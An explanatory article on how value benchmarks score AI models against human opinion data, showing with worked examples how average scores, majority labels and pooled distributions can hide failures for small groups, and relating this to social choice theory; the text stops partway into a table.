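# Average, per-group and worst-group scores in value benchmarks for AI systems

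## What a value benchmark measures and how its single score is made

A value benchmark compares an AI system's answers to contested questions with real people's answers or ratings. Most AI benchmarks have an answer key because they test things like whether a sum is right or a program runs. A question such as whether the state should restrict gun ownership has no answer key, so the benchmark's designers choose a set of people and check how well the system's answers fit theirs. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) calls these people the human reference. The systems tested are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

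A value benchmark usually gives each model one score. Researchers choose a measure that compares the model with people on a single question, then average the results over people and questions. A model can score well on that average and still fit a small group badly.

### One question, from survey to score

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) give the example of a survey question about how much people trust doctors and nurses. In their invented figures, 25% of people answer "a lot", 50% "some", 10% "not much" and 15% "not at all". A language model given the same question puts 60% on "a lot", 20% on "some", 20% on "not much" and 0% on "not at all".

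To find what percentage of a model's answers go to each option, researchers can read off the probability that the model assigns to the option, ask the question many times and count the answers, or tell the model to state the percentages. The choice of method makes a large difference to the score. Kambhatla and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 questions from an international survey on science and health. It scored 59.5% when they drew five single answers to the same wording, 66.2% when the five answers came from five paraphrases, and 89.3% when the model stated percentages outright.

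### The basic measure

The crudest comparison takes the most common human answer as the correct label and checks whether the model gives it. Here people favour "some" and the model favours "a lot", so the model scores 0. This suits someone who only wants to know whether the model gives the most common answer, but it ignores everyone who answered differently, in this case half of the respondents. Kambhatla and colleagues object that many studies do this even within groups, using one majority answer for each group as though its members all agreed.

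Scoring agreement with each respondent counts everyone's answer, and the score is how often the model would agree with a randomly chosen respondent. If the model answers "a lot", it agrees with a quarter of the respondents and scores 0.25. A model that gives one fixed answer can score at most the share of respondents who chose the most popular option, 0.5 here, so that option is still the best answer to give.

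That ceiling goes away if the model has to predict each person separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which a system receives a rater's identity and must predict that rater's label. For yes-or-no labels, the error rate is the share of raters whose label the system gets wrong. For graded labels, it is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the range of the scale. In one item, four raters scored the reply "hi" for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. A system that predicts 1 for all four is off by 0, 2, 0 and 1, an average of 0.75, or 15% of the scale's range of 5. The same calculation applies to moral judgments.

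Someone who cares about the spread of opinion more than about any one person will compare the two distributions directly. The simplest way is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the human shares $P$ and the model's shares $Q$:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

For the doctors question, the distance is half the sum of 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15, which is 0.45. This means that 45% of the model's probability would have to move to other answers for the two distributions to match. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

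Total variation treats the answers as unordered labels, and that misleads when they form a scale. Suppose everybody trusts doctors "a lot". A model that always answers "some" and a model that always answers "not at all" are then equally far off, at a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance repairs this by counting how many steps along the scale each bit of probability has to travel. It is the basis of the opinion-alignment score in OpinionQA, a benchmark that *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced and that researchers still use. With $N$ ordered answer options, the score on one question is

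$$A = 1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

and the benchmark's score is the mean over questions. The model that always answers "some" now gets 0.67 and the one that always answers "not at all" gets 0. On the original figures the Wasserstein distance is 0.55, so the opinion alignment is 1 − 0.55/3, or about 0.82.

That sounds like near agreement. But a model that knew nothing and put 25% on every option would score 0.88. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets, deal with this by rescaling total variation against the uniform guess $U$:

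$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

On the SimBench scale, a perfect match gets 100 and the uniform guess gets 0. The best of the 45 models in the 2025 paper reached 40.8. The doctors example gets −80, because the model is further from the human answers than an even spread is. (In practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average over the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero on questions where people split evenly.) So the same pair of distributions can score 0, 0.25, 0.82 or −80, and comparing scores from different benchmarks is of little use.

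In the example, the model gives no weight to "not at all", the answer 15% of people chose. A distance includes this gap in its total but doesn't identify it, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend a separate check for answers that people give and the model leaves out.

Coverage is designed to address that concern in written answers, which have no fixed options to choose from. It measures what fraction of people's viewpoints on a question are represented in the model's response. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in OvertonBench, a benchmark named after the Overton window, the range of views considered reasonable in public debate. Participants are sorted into opinion groups by how they vote on each other's statements. A viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it rate the response at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective.

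Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose a response reflects only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by about 5%). Plain coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint is weighted by the share of participants who held it, coverage is about 0.66.

A model could raise its coverage by listing every view imaginable, including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a measure they call validity, the fraction of the model's viewpoints that people support.

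### From many comparisons to one average

Now let the respondents fall into $G$ groups. The group score $s_g$ is the basic measure computed for the members of group $g$ only, and $w_g$ is that group's share of all respondents. There are two common ways to combine the group scores:

$$\text{respondent-weighted average} = \sum_{g} w_g\, s_g$$

$$\text{equal-group average} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} s_g$$

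The technical literature calls the respondent-weighted average the micro-average and the equal-group average the macro-average. If one group has 90% of the respondents and a score of 0.80, and another has 10% and a score of 0.50, the micro-average is (0.9 × 0.80) + (0.1 × 0.50) = 0.77, and the macro-average is (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65. The two coverage figures for gun control are the same two averages, taken over viewpoints instead of groups, with each viewpoint scored 1 or 0.

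The respondent-weighted average describes how well the model fits a typical person, and the equal-group average describes how well it fits a typical group. Neither is correct in general, and Wu and Bodhwani argue that the choice should depend on the claim a researcher wants to make. They also discuss reporting the worst-group score, which is the lowest score of any group, alongside the average. Both averages assume a partition, meaning that every respondent belongs to exactly one group. Age bands meet this condition, but "women" and "Catholics" overlap, so adding up their scores would count Catholic women twice.

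How participants are recruited affects which average a benchmark reports. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity, politics and country, aiming for similar numbers in each of 22 categories regardless of the category's share of the population. A plain mean over such a sample tends towards the equal-group average. Petrova and colleagues weight their results back to census proportions, so their headline ranking reflects the make-up of the population.

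The respondent-weighted average of the group scores equals the score for the whole population if the basic measure is agreement with each respondent, but the two can differ if the measure is a distance between distributions. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% choose option A and in the other 20% do, but the model, answering for each group in turn, reverses the two figures. The total variation distance is 0.6 for each group but 0 when the groups are pooled, because both the people and the model then split 50–50. By the triangle inequality, the distance between pooled distributions is never larger than the weighted average of the group distances. A "population score" based on a distance may therefore be better than the respondent-weighted average of the group scores, so readers need to know which of the two a benchmark reports.

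The score also averages over questions, and someone has to choose their weights. Hu and colleagues cap each dataset at 500 questions so that the largest surveys do not dominate the score. Datasets with fewer questions count for proportionally less.

### Two kinds of minority, and whose judgment counts

The word "minority" has two meanings in this field. A demographic minority is a group that makes up a small share of the population, such as a small religious group. An opinion minority is the people who hold a less common view on one question. The 15% who do not trust doctors at all are an opinion minority, and they may come from every age group and religion. A religious group with 3% of the population is a demographic minority, but if most of its members answer "some", those members are in the opinion majority on this question.

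OpinionQA reports results for 60 demographic groups in the United States. OvertonBench groups people by their opinion on each issue, so the same person can belong to a large group on gun control and a tiny one on climate policy. A low score for a small group in OvertonBench therefore does not show that any demographic minority fares badly. Dissenters within a demographic group can also still fare badly when every demographic group scores well.

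Readers can also easily confuse the people a question is about with the people whose judgments set the target. A benchmark can include hundreds of questions about minorities and have almost nobody from those minorities in its human reference. For example, a national survey might include a question on whether mosques may broadcast the call to prayer. The question is about Muslims, but the human reference is the national sample, which may include few of them. A model could match that sample perfectly and still give an answer that most Muslims reject.

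### Where the human answers come from

National and cross-national opinion surveys are a main source of human data for current value benchmarks. OpinionQA uses a Pew Research Center panel, and SimBench adds other surveys, such as the Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey.

Rater panels are smaller. The raters label short texts, and the dataset records details about each rater. In the LeWiDi competition, the sarcasm data include each rater's age and gender, and the irony data also include ethnicity.

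In the third kind of data, participants judge answers that models have written. Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 participants each talk to two anonymous models side by side and choose between them. OpenAI had people rank four answers to a prompt by their own preference. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed model answers to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries, and separately released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Participants in such studies can't pick an answer that isn't on offer, a weakness that surveys with a well-chosen list of options avoid. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers at a time from a model in the usual way, 60 to 80% of the sets had no answer that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. For their survey, they curated the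 model answers by hand so that each question offered a balanced answer and one from either end of a value dimension.

Nearly all of these datasets record who the respondents are, which permits a breakdown by group, but a dataset may still have too few people in each group. The irony data in LeWiDi come from 506 raters, with about five on each item. If raters are assigned to items at random, a group that makes up a tenth of the panel has no rater on roughly six items in ten. In OvertonBench, 1,208 people each answered three of the 60 questions, or about 60 people per question, so the 5% with the mixed view on guns would be about three people. Hu and colleagues found that only five of their 20 datasets had enough participants for reliable results by a single attribute, such as age, and none had enough for groups defined by two attributes, such as women aged 30 to 49.

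## How a high average can hide failure for a small group

Averaging can hide how badly a model does on a small group. Most value benchmarks include few members of such a group, so the model's errors on them have little effect on the average. A majority vote among raters can also discard the group's answers before anyone scores the model. And when a benchmark compares whole populations, an error for one group can cancel the opposite error for another.

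### A small share of the people is a small share of the error

Suppose 1,000 people from four groups answer a benchmark's questions. The score measures how often a model agrees with each respondent, so 0.90 for group A means that the model gives the same answer as a member of A 90% of the time.

| Group | Respondents | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| B | 200 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
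| C | 80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| D | 20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Respondent-weighted average | 1,000 | 0.850 | 0.835 |

Anyone who chooses by the average will choose Model 1, although three of the four groups do better with Model 2. On a typical question, Model 1's answer agrees with 42 more people in group A than Model 2's does, and with 27 fewer in the other groups (8 in B, 8 in C and 11 in D). The net gain of 15 people in 1,000 gives Model 1 its lead of 0.015. But Model 1's answers disagree with members of D four times out of five. D's score of 0.20 is uncertain because it comes from only 20 people, but if every group had 100 times as many respondents and the same scores, Model 1 would still lead by 0.015.

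Group A is 35 times the size of D, so one extra point for A raises the average as much as 35 extra points for D. A developer trying to raise the average has little reason to look at D. Raising D's score from 0.20 to a perfect 1.00 would add 0.016 to Model 1's average, as would raising A's score by 0.023.

It's possible to work out exactly how badly a group can do under a given average. Let $e$ be the overall error (one minus the average), $e_g$ the error for group $g$, and $w_g$ the group's share of respondents. No group's error can be negative, so

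$$e=\sum_g w_g e_g \;\ge\; w_g e_g \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_g \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{e}{w_g}\right)$$

In the worst case for a group, all of the error falls on its members, so its error is at most the overall error divided by the group's share. Model 1's overall error is 0.15, so A's error is at most 0.15/0.70, or 0.21, and B's is at most 0.75. For C and D the bound is above 1, so the average doesn't limit their error. A model could disagree with every member of both groups on every question and still average 0.85.

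The average guarantees that D's score is above zero only if the average exceeds 0.98, because the overall error must be smaller than D's share of 0.02. Guaranteeing D a score of at least 0.5 requires an average of at least 0.99.

### What the weights do in OvertonBench

The best weighted score any model gets on OvertonBench is 0.53, well below such averages. The benchmark is useful here because Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish both unweighted and weighted coverage for the same responses.

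The study covered eight models current in early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Its 1,208 participants were a representative American sample by age, gender, ethnicity and party. They wrote a short answer to each question before they rated the models' responses and voted on at least ten statements by other people. The algorithm that sorted participants into opinion groups chose the number of groups separately for each question, and it found between 3 and 19 groups per question on the 15 political questions.

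OpenAI's o4-mini produced the gun-control response that covered two of six viewpoints, scoring 0.33 unweighted and about 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none of the six. Even the best response left out four viewpoints and about a third of the participants, yet its weighted score still looks fairly high.

The unweighted score can mislead in the other direction. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints, so both scored 0.50. But only 7% of participants held the viewpoints Claude covered, while 86% held those Llama covered.

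Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated the score of an imaginary model that satisfied only the largest opinion group on each question. It would score 0.524 on the weighted version of the benchmark, higher than every real model except DeepSeek V3 (0.530). On the unweighted version it would score 0.169, below all the real models, which score between 0.35 and 0.42.

Seven real models do worse than this, which is odd because it means they often fail to cover even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, because people who hold the same view don't all agree on whether a response represents it. The coverage threshold, an average rating of 4 out of 5, probably makes large groups even harder to cover. If half of all participants rate a response 5 and the other half rate it 2, a viewpoint with forty holders will average about 3.5 and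 miss the threshold, but a viewpoint with one holder will pass half the time. Large groups did not get lower ratings overall, since the correlation between a group's size and its average rating was weakly positive, at 0.25.

Some of the viewpoints have only one holder. On gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, scoring 0.15 unweighted and 0.82 when weighted by the number of people holding each viewpoint. The published shares are consistent with a sample of 61 people, 50 of whom held the two covered views. That leaves 11 people for the other 11 viewpoints, or one each. The low unweighted score therefore reflects a failure to cover the separate views of 11 individuals rather than those of 11 communities.

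Even when the models are pooled, so that a viewpoint counts as covered if any of the eight responses covers it, the weighted score is only 0.77. On an average question, 23% of participants therefore belonged to an opinion group that no model represented.

The average over questions hides failures in the same way as the average over people. Of the 60 questions, 45 concern everyday values, such as family, work and religion, and 15 concern American politics. DeepSeek V3 has the best weighted score overall because it gets 0.617 on the everyday questions, but it gets 0.271 on the political ones, so it is a poor choice for someone who mostly asks about politics. The scores for o4-mini are 0.468 on the everyday questions and 0.540 on the political ones. If the two sets of questions counted equally, o4-mini would lead with 0.504 and DeepSeek V3 would drop to 0.444.

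Poole-Dayan and colleagues have since scored three newer models on the political questions by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how each participant would have rated the new responses, based on the participant's written answer and ratings of other responses. The predicted unweighted scores are 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest of the eleven models. These predictions can be well off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a predicted score of 0.33 but scored 0.23 with people, while o4-mini has a predicted score of 0.30 but scored 0.36 with people. The three newer models date from 2025, and their developers have released successors.

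### People who know that they are in the minority

OvertonBench infers its opinion groups from votes and doesn't record whether participants feel outnumbered. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) does, in a study of public consultations, where a language model might condense hundreds of comments into a summary for policymakers. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives, and asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Several models then summarised the opinions, and an automatic judge rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

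Every model did worse for people who thought they were in the minority. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers then looked for minorities without relying on what people believed about themselves. They used software to find the tenth of opinions that were least like others on the same side or theme. One such opinion was that tariffs help restart conversations about race. For most models, these unusual opinions scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random subsets of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap.

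The overlap between people who said they were in the minority and people with unusual reasons was below 10%. The first group often wrote hesitantly and held fairly ordinary opinions, while the second mostly didn't know their reasons were unusual. A benchmark that covers only one of these groups will miss most of the other.

Gaps like these barely move an average. If a tenth of opinions score 0.03 lower than the rest, the overall average falls by 0.003. The study's main ranking of 18 models has margins of error between 0.003 and 0.006, so a model could close the gap completely and nobody would notice from its rank. Yet the largest gap on tariffs, 0.08, is bigger than the distance between the best and worst models in that ranking, which run from 0.622 to 0.550. (The ranking averages representation with three other qualities, so the comparison is rough.)

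The main weakness of this evidence is the judge, a small model that the researchers trained on 3,600 human judgments. Its scores correlate only moderately with people's (about 0.48), though better than those of the general-purpose models they tried. If the judge tends to miss unusual opinions that a summary does include, some of the gap comes from the judge rather than the summaries.

### Majority labels remove the evidence

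In the cases so far, the failure is still in the data, and anyone who computes group scores can find it. Majority labels, which treat the most common answer to each item as correct, are a more serious problem because they can remove dissenting answers from the data.

Suppose the questions in the running example are yes-or-no, groups A, B and C always answer "yes", and D always answers "no". The majority label is "yes" on every item, so a model that always answers "yes" has 100% accuracy but agrees with D 0% of the time. Scoring the model by its agreement with each respondent would instead give 98%, which at least shows that some respondents disagree.

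Breaking the results down by group doesn't reveal the problem if the breakdown uses the same labels. The model's accuracy on the items that D's members rated is also 100%. Finding the problem requires the answers that D's members gave, which a dataset with only the final labels doesn't include.

Majority voting can shrink a minority view even when each item has only a few raters. Suppose 10% of raters always disagree with the other 90%, and each item goes to three raters chosen at random. The dissenters win the vote only when they make up at least two of the three, which happens on 2.8% of items. With five raters per item, they win on 0.9%. If the dissenters all belong to one group, the same group is outvoted each time.

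In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses for toxicity and four other qualities. Each response had about three raters on average, and they disagreed 85% of the time. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so a response's label could depend on the mix of men and women who rated it.

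Ali and colleagues then trained models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. This suggests that a majority vote discards useful information, but the experiment tested training methods, and a less toxic model does not necessarily fit minority raters better.

Criticism of majority labels is older than most current value benchmarks. Ali and colleagues cite two papers from 2022, one by Gordon and colleagues and one by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, for the point that voting or averaging can erase minority perspectives. Both papers are also early examples of modelling individual annotators, which helps recover the views that a vote removes. The LeWiDi competition's task of predicting each rater's label follows the same idea. In 2023, OpinionQA applied a related approach to opinion polls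 by keeping the full distribution of answers for each demographic group.

### Errors in opposite directions

Comparing distributions avoids the problem of majority labels, but it allows errors to cancel if the comparison uses the whole population at once. That is what happened with the two equal groups in the example from Wu and Bodhwani, where the model swapped their figures of 80% and 20%. For a question with two options, let $d_g$ be the model's share for option A minus the human share in group $g$. The two ways of scoring are then

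$$\text{population distance}=\Big|\sum_g w_g d_g\Big| \qquad\qquad \text{average group distance}=\sum_g w_g\,|d_g|$$

The population distance adds the errors of −0.6 and +0.6 before taking the absolute value, so they cancel and the result is 0. The $e/w$ bound applies only to the average group distance. Applying it to the population distance, with $e=0$, would wrongly imply that neither group had any error.

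A small error in the opposite direction among everyone else can cancel a large error for a small group. Suppose that every member of D chooses option A, but the model never chooses it when answering for D. This is the largest possible error for D, but it lowers the model's population figure by only 0.02. If the model also overestimates support for option A among everyone else by about two percentage points, the population distance is zero.

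A more ordinary case than the reversal is a model that gives the same distribution for every group. With the same two groups, a model that always splits 50–50 also matches the population perfectly, but its distribution is 0.3 away from each group's.

If a model has one distribution for everybody and that distribution matches the population's, the model is as far from each group as the population is. Suppose again that everyone in D chooses option A, and that 40% of everyone else does. The population figure is 41.2%. A model that gives exactly this figure is 1.2 percentage points away from the large group and 58.8 away from D. It would be unfair to call this a defect of the model, since no single distribution could match both groups, but a perfect population score still doesn't show that the model reflects D's opinions.

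Measures of political slant have a similar weakness. A model that leans left on half of the questions and right on the other half can score as neutral on average, and a bland answer can look neutral because it leaves most views out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with slant ratings from a separate study, using the seven models and 15 questions the two studies shared. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. For example, o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the slant study. Seven models are too few for the correlation to be strong evidence.

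### An improvement that leaves some groups worse off

Averages can also mislead about changes to a model. Kambhatla and colleagues tested a simple correction, or calibration, for models that predict survey answers. They fitted a regression that converts the percentages a model gives for each answer option into the real survey percentages, then applied it to questions not used to fit it. Across 15 models, three surveys and several ways of prompting, the calibration raised opinion alignment by an average of 16.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it helped in 94.8% of the settings.

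Their third research question was whether it helped everyone. To answer it, they looked at five models and at the method in which the model states its percentages outright. This was generally the most accurate method to begin with, so the average gain was smaller, at about 5 points. These are the results for some of the 18 world regions in the survey on science and health:

| Region | Before | After | Change |
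|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 | +11.5 |
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 | +11.4 |
| Central America and Mexico | 74.1 | 84.9 | +10.8 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 | +10.6 |
| Western Europe | 86.3 | 85.7 | −0.6 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 | −2.1 |
| Central Asia | 84.7 | 82.5 | −2.2 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 | −3.0 |
| All groups in the survey | 82.3 | 87.5 | +5.2 |

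The average hid losses in four regions, but all four were among the better served, and the four regions that started lowest gained the most. The gap between the best and worst regions fell from 16.6 points to 8.3, which many people would call a fairer result.

The pattern arose because the prompts did not mention any region. One set of percentages had to serve all 18 regions, and the same regression corrected it for all of them. Moving those percentages closer to Southern Africa's answers could easily move them away from Australia's.

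The table averages the results of five models, which makes the losses look smaller than they were in some of them. For Llama 3.2, alignment over all groups rose from 84.8 to 89.0, while its score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 94.7 to 83.5. OLMo 2, a much smaller model that started from a low level, improved for every region and raised the averages. Without it, the average loss for Australia and New Zealand is 5.1 points instead of 3.0. Claude 3.5 got slightly worse overall, and 12 of its 18 regional scores fell.

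Each group's score in these figures depends on only four to six test examples, and Kambhatla and colleagues found few statistically significant differences for individual groups. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that scores can fall for some regions while the average rises than that the same regions would lose in a larger test.

On the OpinionQA questions, calibration did not lower average alignment for any of the five political groups. Alignment rose from 83.9 to 87.1 for moderates and from 76.8 to 80.0 for people who called themselves very conservative, so the gap between these two groups stayed at 7.1 points. A report that gave only the overall rise, from 83.5 to 86.7, would leave out both the gap and that calibration did not narrow it.

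### When a small group should count for little

One objection is that Group D is 2% of the population, so it should have 2% of the weight, and the average should barely change with D's score.

For some purposes that is right. If a polling company uses a model to estimate how many people support a policy, D should count for 2% because D is 2% of the people. Giving each of the four groups a quarter of the weight would make the estimate worse. Wu and Bodhwani treat matching the shares of opinion in a population as a separate aim from covering the range of views that people hold, and a benchmark for the first aim has good reason to weight by population. (It should still compare groups separately if anyone plans to use the group estimates, because of the cancellation problem.)

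The objection fails when a developer claims that a model serves everyone or respects the values of all its users. Such a claim covers each group, and a model can average 0.85 while failing completely for D. If D were smaller, the average would be even weaker evidence about it, because the upper bound on a group's error rises as the group's share falls.

Model 1's answers agree with 15 more people in every 1,000, so a person who cares only about total agreement has a consistent reason to prefer it. But then the claim should be that the model's answers agree with as many people as possible, which members of D can weigh for themselves. Groups B, C and D also make up 30% of the respondents together, and Model 1 is the worse choice for all three.

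The objection is stronger against giving every viewpoint the same weight. Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced their weighted score because there can be many rare views, and they did not want to penalise omitting a very rare view as heavily as omitting a common one. They start from a definition in which a reasonable answer has some evidence behind it or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". A view held by one person in a sample of 61 doesn't obviously meet the second condition. Equal weights would still give each of the 11 viewpoints on conversion therapy that only one person held as much influence on the score as a view that dozens of people share.

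## When the same group loses every disagreement

Giving every group equal weight stops a large group from dominating the average. But the average still doesn't show whether a model's errors are spread across groups or always fall on the same one. Suppose groups P, Q and R have 100 members each and answer ten yes-or-no questions. Members of each group always agree with each other, and on every question one group disagrees with the other two.

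| Question | P | Q | R | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 10 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Model 3 agrees with P on six questions, with Q on six and with R on four. Model 4 agrees with P on eight, with Q on eight and with R on none. Each model has 16 agreements out of a possible 30, an average of 0.53. Since the groups are the same size, the respondent-weighted and equal-group averages are identical.

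The group scores do show the difference, as long as researchers average each group's scores over the questions before looking for the worst group. On any single question, some group loses under both models.

### Counting wins on contested items

A contested item is a question on which the typical answers of two groups differ. P and R disagree on questions 1 to 8, Q and R on questions 1 to 6 and 9 to 10, and P and Q on questions 7 to 10. The contested-win rate is the share of those items on which the model gives a particular group's answer. For group $g$ against group $h$, it is

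$$r_{g,h}=\frac{\text{contested items on which the model gives } g\text{'s answer}}{\text{all contested items between } g \text{ and } h}$$

Under Model 3, R wins three of its eight contested items against P and three of its eight against Q (37.5% each). Under Model 4, it wins none. P and Q split their four contested items evenly under both models, so under Model 4 R loses every disagreement but no group wins all of its own. That can't happen with only two groups and two answers, because one group then wins whatever the other loses.

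Questions on which everyone agrees hide these losses. Suppose the benchmark has 90 more questions, all three groups give the same answer to each, and both models give it too. Model 4's average rises from 0.53 to 0.95 and R's group score from 0 to 0.90, although the model still never takes R's side. The gap between R's scores under the two models shrinks from 0.40 to 0.04. With two groups, if $c$ is the share of items that are contested and the model always gives the shared answer on the rest, a group's score is

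$$s_g = (1-c) + c\,r_g$$

A group that loses every disagreement therefore still scores $1-c$, which is high on any benchmark with few contested items.

The contested-win rate also has limits. When a question has more than two answer options, a model can give an answer that neither group favours, so both lose. A response that presents both sides fairly has no winner, so viewpoint coverage is a better measure for such responses. The rate ignores members who disagree with their own group, because it uses only each group's typical answer, usually the most common one.

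### Why a permanent winner may not be a dictator

In an implicit dictatorship, a model's answers follow one group or person whenever people disagree, though nobody chose that rule. The word "dictator" has a stricter meaning in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, except in the simplest cases, every procedure for combining people's rankings breaks at least one of a short list of conditions. The procedure must handle any set of coherent rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's preferences between those two, and have no dictator. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) defines a dictator as one person whose preference for A over B always puts A above B in the social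 ranking, whatever others prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* also treats non-dictatorship as a condition on procedures.

A dictator in Arrow's sense gets their way no matter what others prefer, and this includes preferences that nobody in the actual population has. A benchmark has only one set of human answers, so it can show that a model's answers match someone's views but not that this person controls the model's answers. Suppose a population has two unanimous groups, one of 70 people and one of 30, and decides everything by majority vote. The outcomes match the views of each of the 70 on every question, but none of them is a dictator, since any one of them could change their mind without changing the result. The 70 as a bloc come closer to Arrow's definition, because if they vote together they win whatever the other 30 prefer.

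Model training can produce this pattern without anyone deciding that the larger group should always win. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model that predicts which response people prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this method treats conflicting preferences as noise around one shared standard. Before fitting the reward model, many developers also reduce the comparisons on each pair to a majority label, which discards the smaller group's preferences.

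Keeping all the comparisons may not help the smaller group much. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for the trained model, in which a parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. If the model starts with no preference between two responses and 70% of people prefer the first, the odds of the first become $(0.7/0.3)^\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the model gives the larger group's response 70% of the time. With $\beta=5$, it does so 98.6% of the time, so the smaller group's contested-win rate falls from 30% to 1.4%.

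To test whether one group controls a model's answers, researchers can change the preference data and retrain the model. Suppose 45% of raters are young, 35% are middle-aged and 20% are old. The young and the middle-aged always agree, the old always disagree with them, and the model always gives the young people's answer. The model may be following the majority or only the young. If researchers reverse the middle-aged raters' answers and retrain, a model that follows the majority will switch, because the middle-aged and the old now make up a 55% majority, while a model that follows the young will not. Reversing the young people's answers instead would make both models switch, so the test should change other raters' answers and leave those of the group suspected of control unchanged.

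Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, define a related test of influence. They fit a model to everyone's preferences, fit it again without one person's data, and calculate how much better or worse off each of the others becomes. This works well only with a lot of data per person. The effects calculated from two random halves of the data correlated at 0.90 in a kidney allocation dataset with about 480 comparisons per person, but at 0.39 in a dataset of model responses with about 57 comparisons per person. These were small models with a few features, and repeating the test on a large chatbot would require its training data and the money to retrain it.

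### What happens when a system averages preferences

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how often a minority wins under a rule that seems to give everyone a say. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed the rule for self-driving cars in 2018, using answers from the Moral Machine project, which asked millions of people whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Each person's answers are turned into a preference vector, a list of weights on features such as the number of pedestrians killed. A person's score for an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The car would average everyone's vectors and choose the outcome with the highest score under the averaged vector.

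Feffer and colleagues reduce the population to a minority with share $\alpha$ and a majority with share $1-\alpha$. They assume that:

- everyone in a group has the same preference vector, and both groups' vectors have length 1;
- people report their preferences truthfully;
- the outcomes come from a spherically symmetric distribution, so the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction.

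Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two groups' vectors. Each vector divides the possible differences between two outcomes into two halves, one where the group prefers the first outcome and one where it prefers the second. The groups' halves match except in two wedges of angle $\varphi$, so the groups disagree on a fraction $\varphi/180°$ of all pairs of outcomes.

The average vector lies between the groups' vectors, at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's. It goes against the majority on a fraction $\psi/180°$ of pairs, and the minority wins all of these. Dividing by the fraction of pairs that are contested gives the minority's contested-win rate:

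$$r=\frac{\psi}{\varphi}, \qquad \tan\psi=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

For a 30% minority at 90 degrees to the majority, $\tan\psi$ is 0.3/0.7 and $\psi$ is 23.2 degrees. The minority wins 23.2/90 of the disagreements, or about 26%. At 150 degrees, $\psi$ is 18.8 degrees and the rate is about 12.5%. The same formula gives these rates for other angles and for a smaller minority:

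| Angle between groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Wins for a 30% minority | Wins for a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
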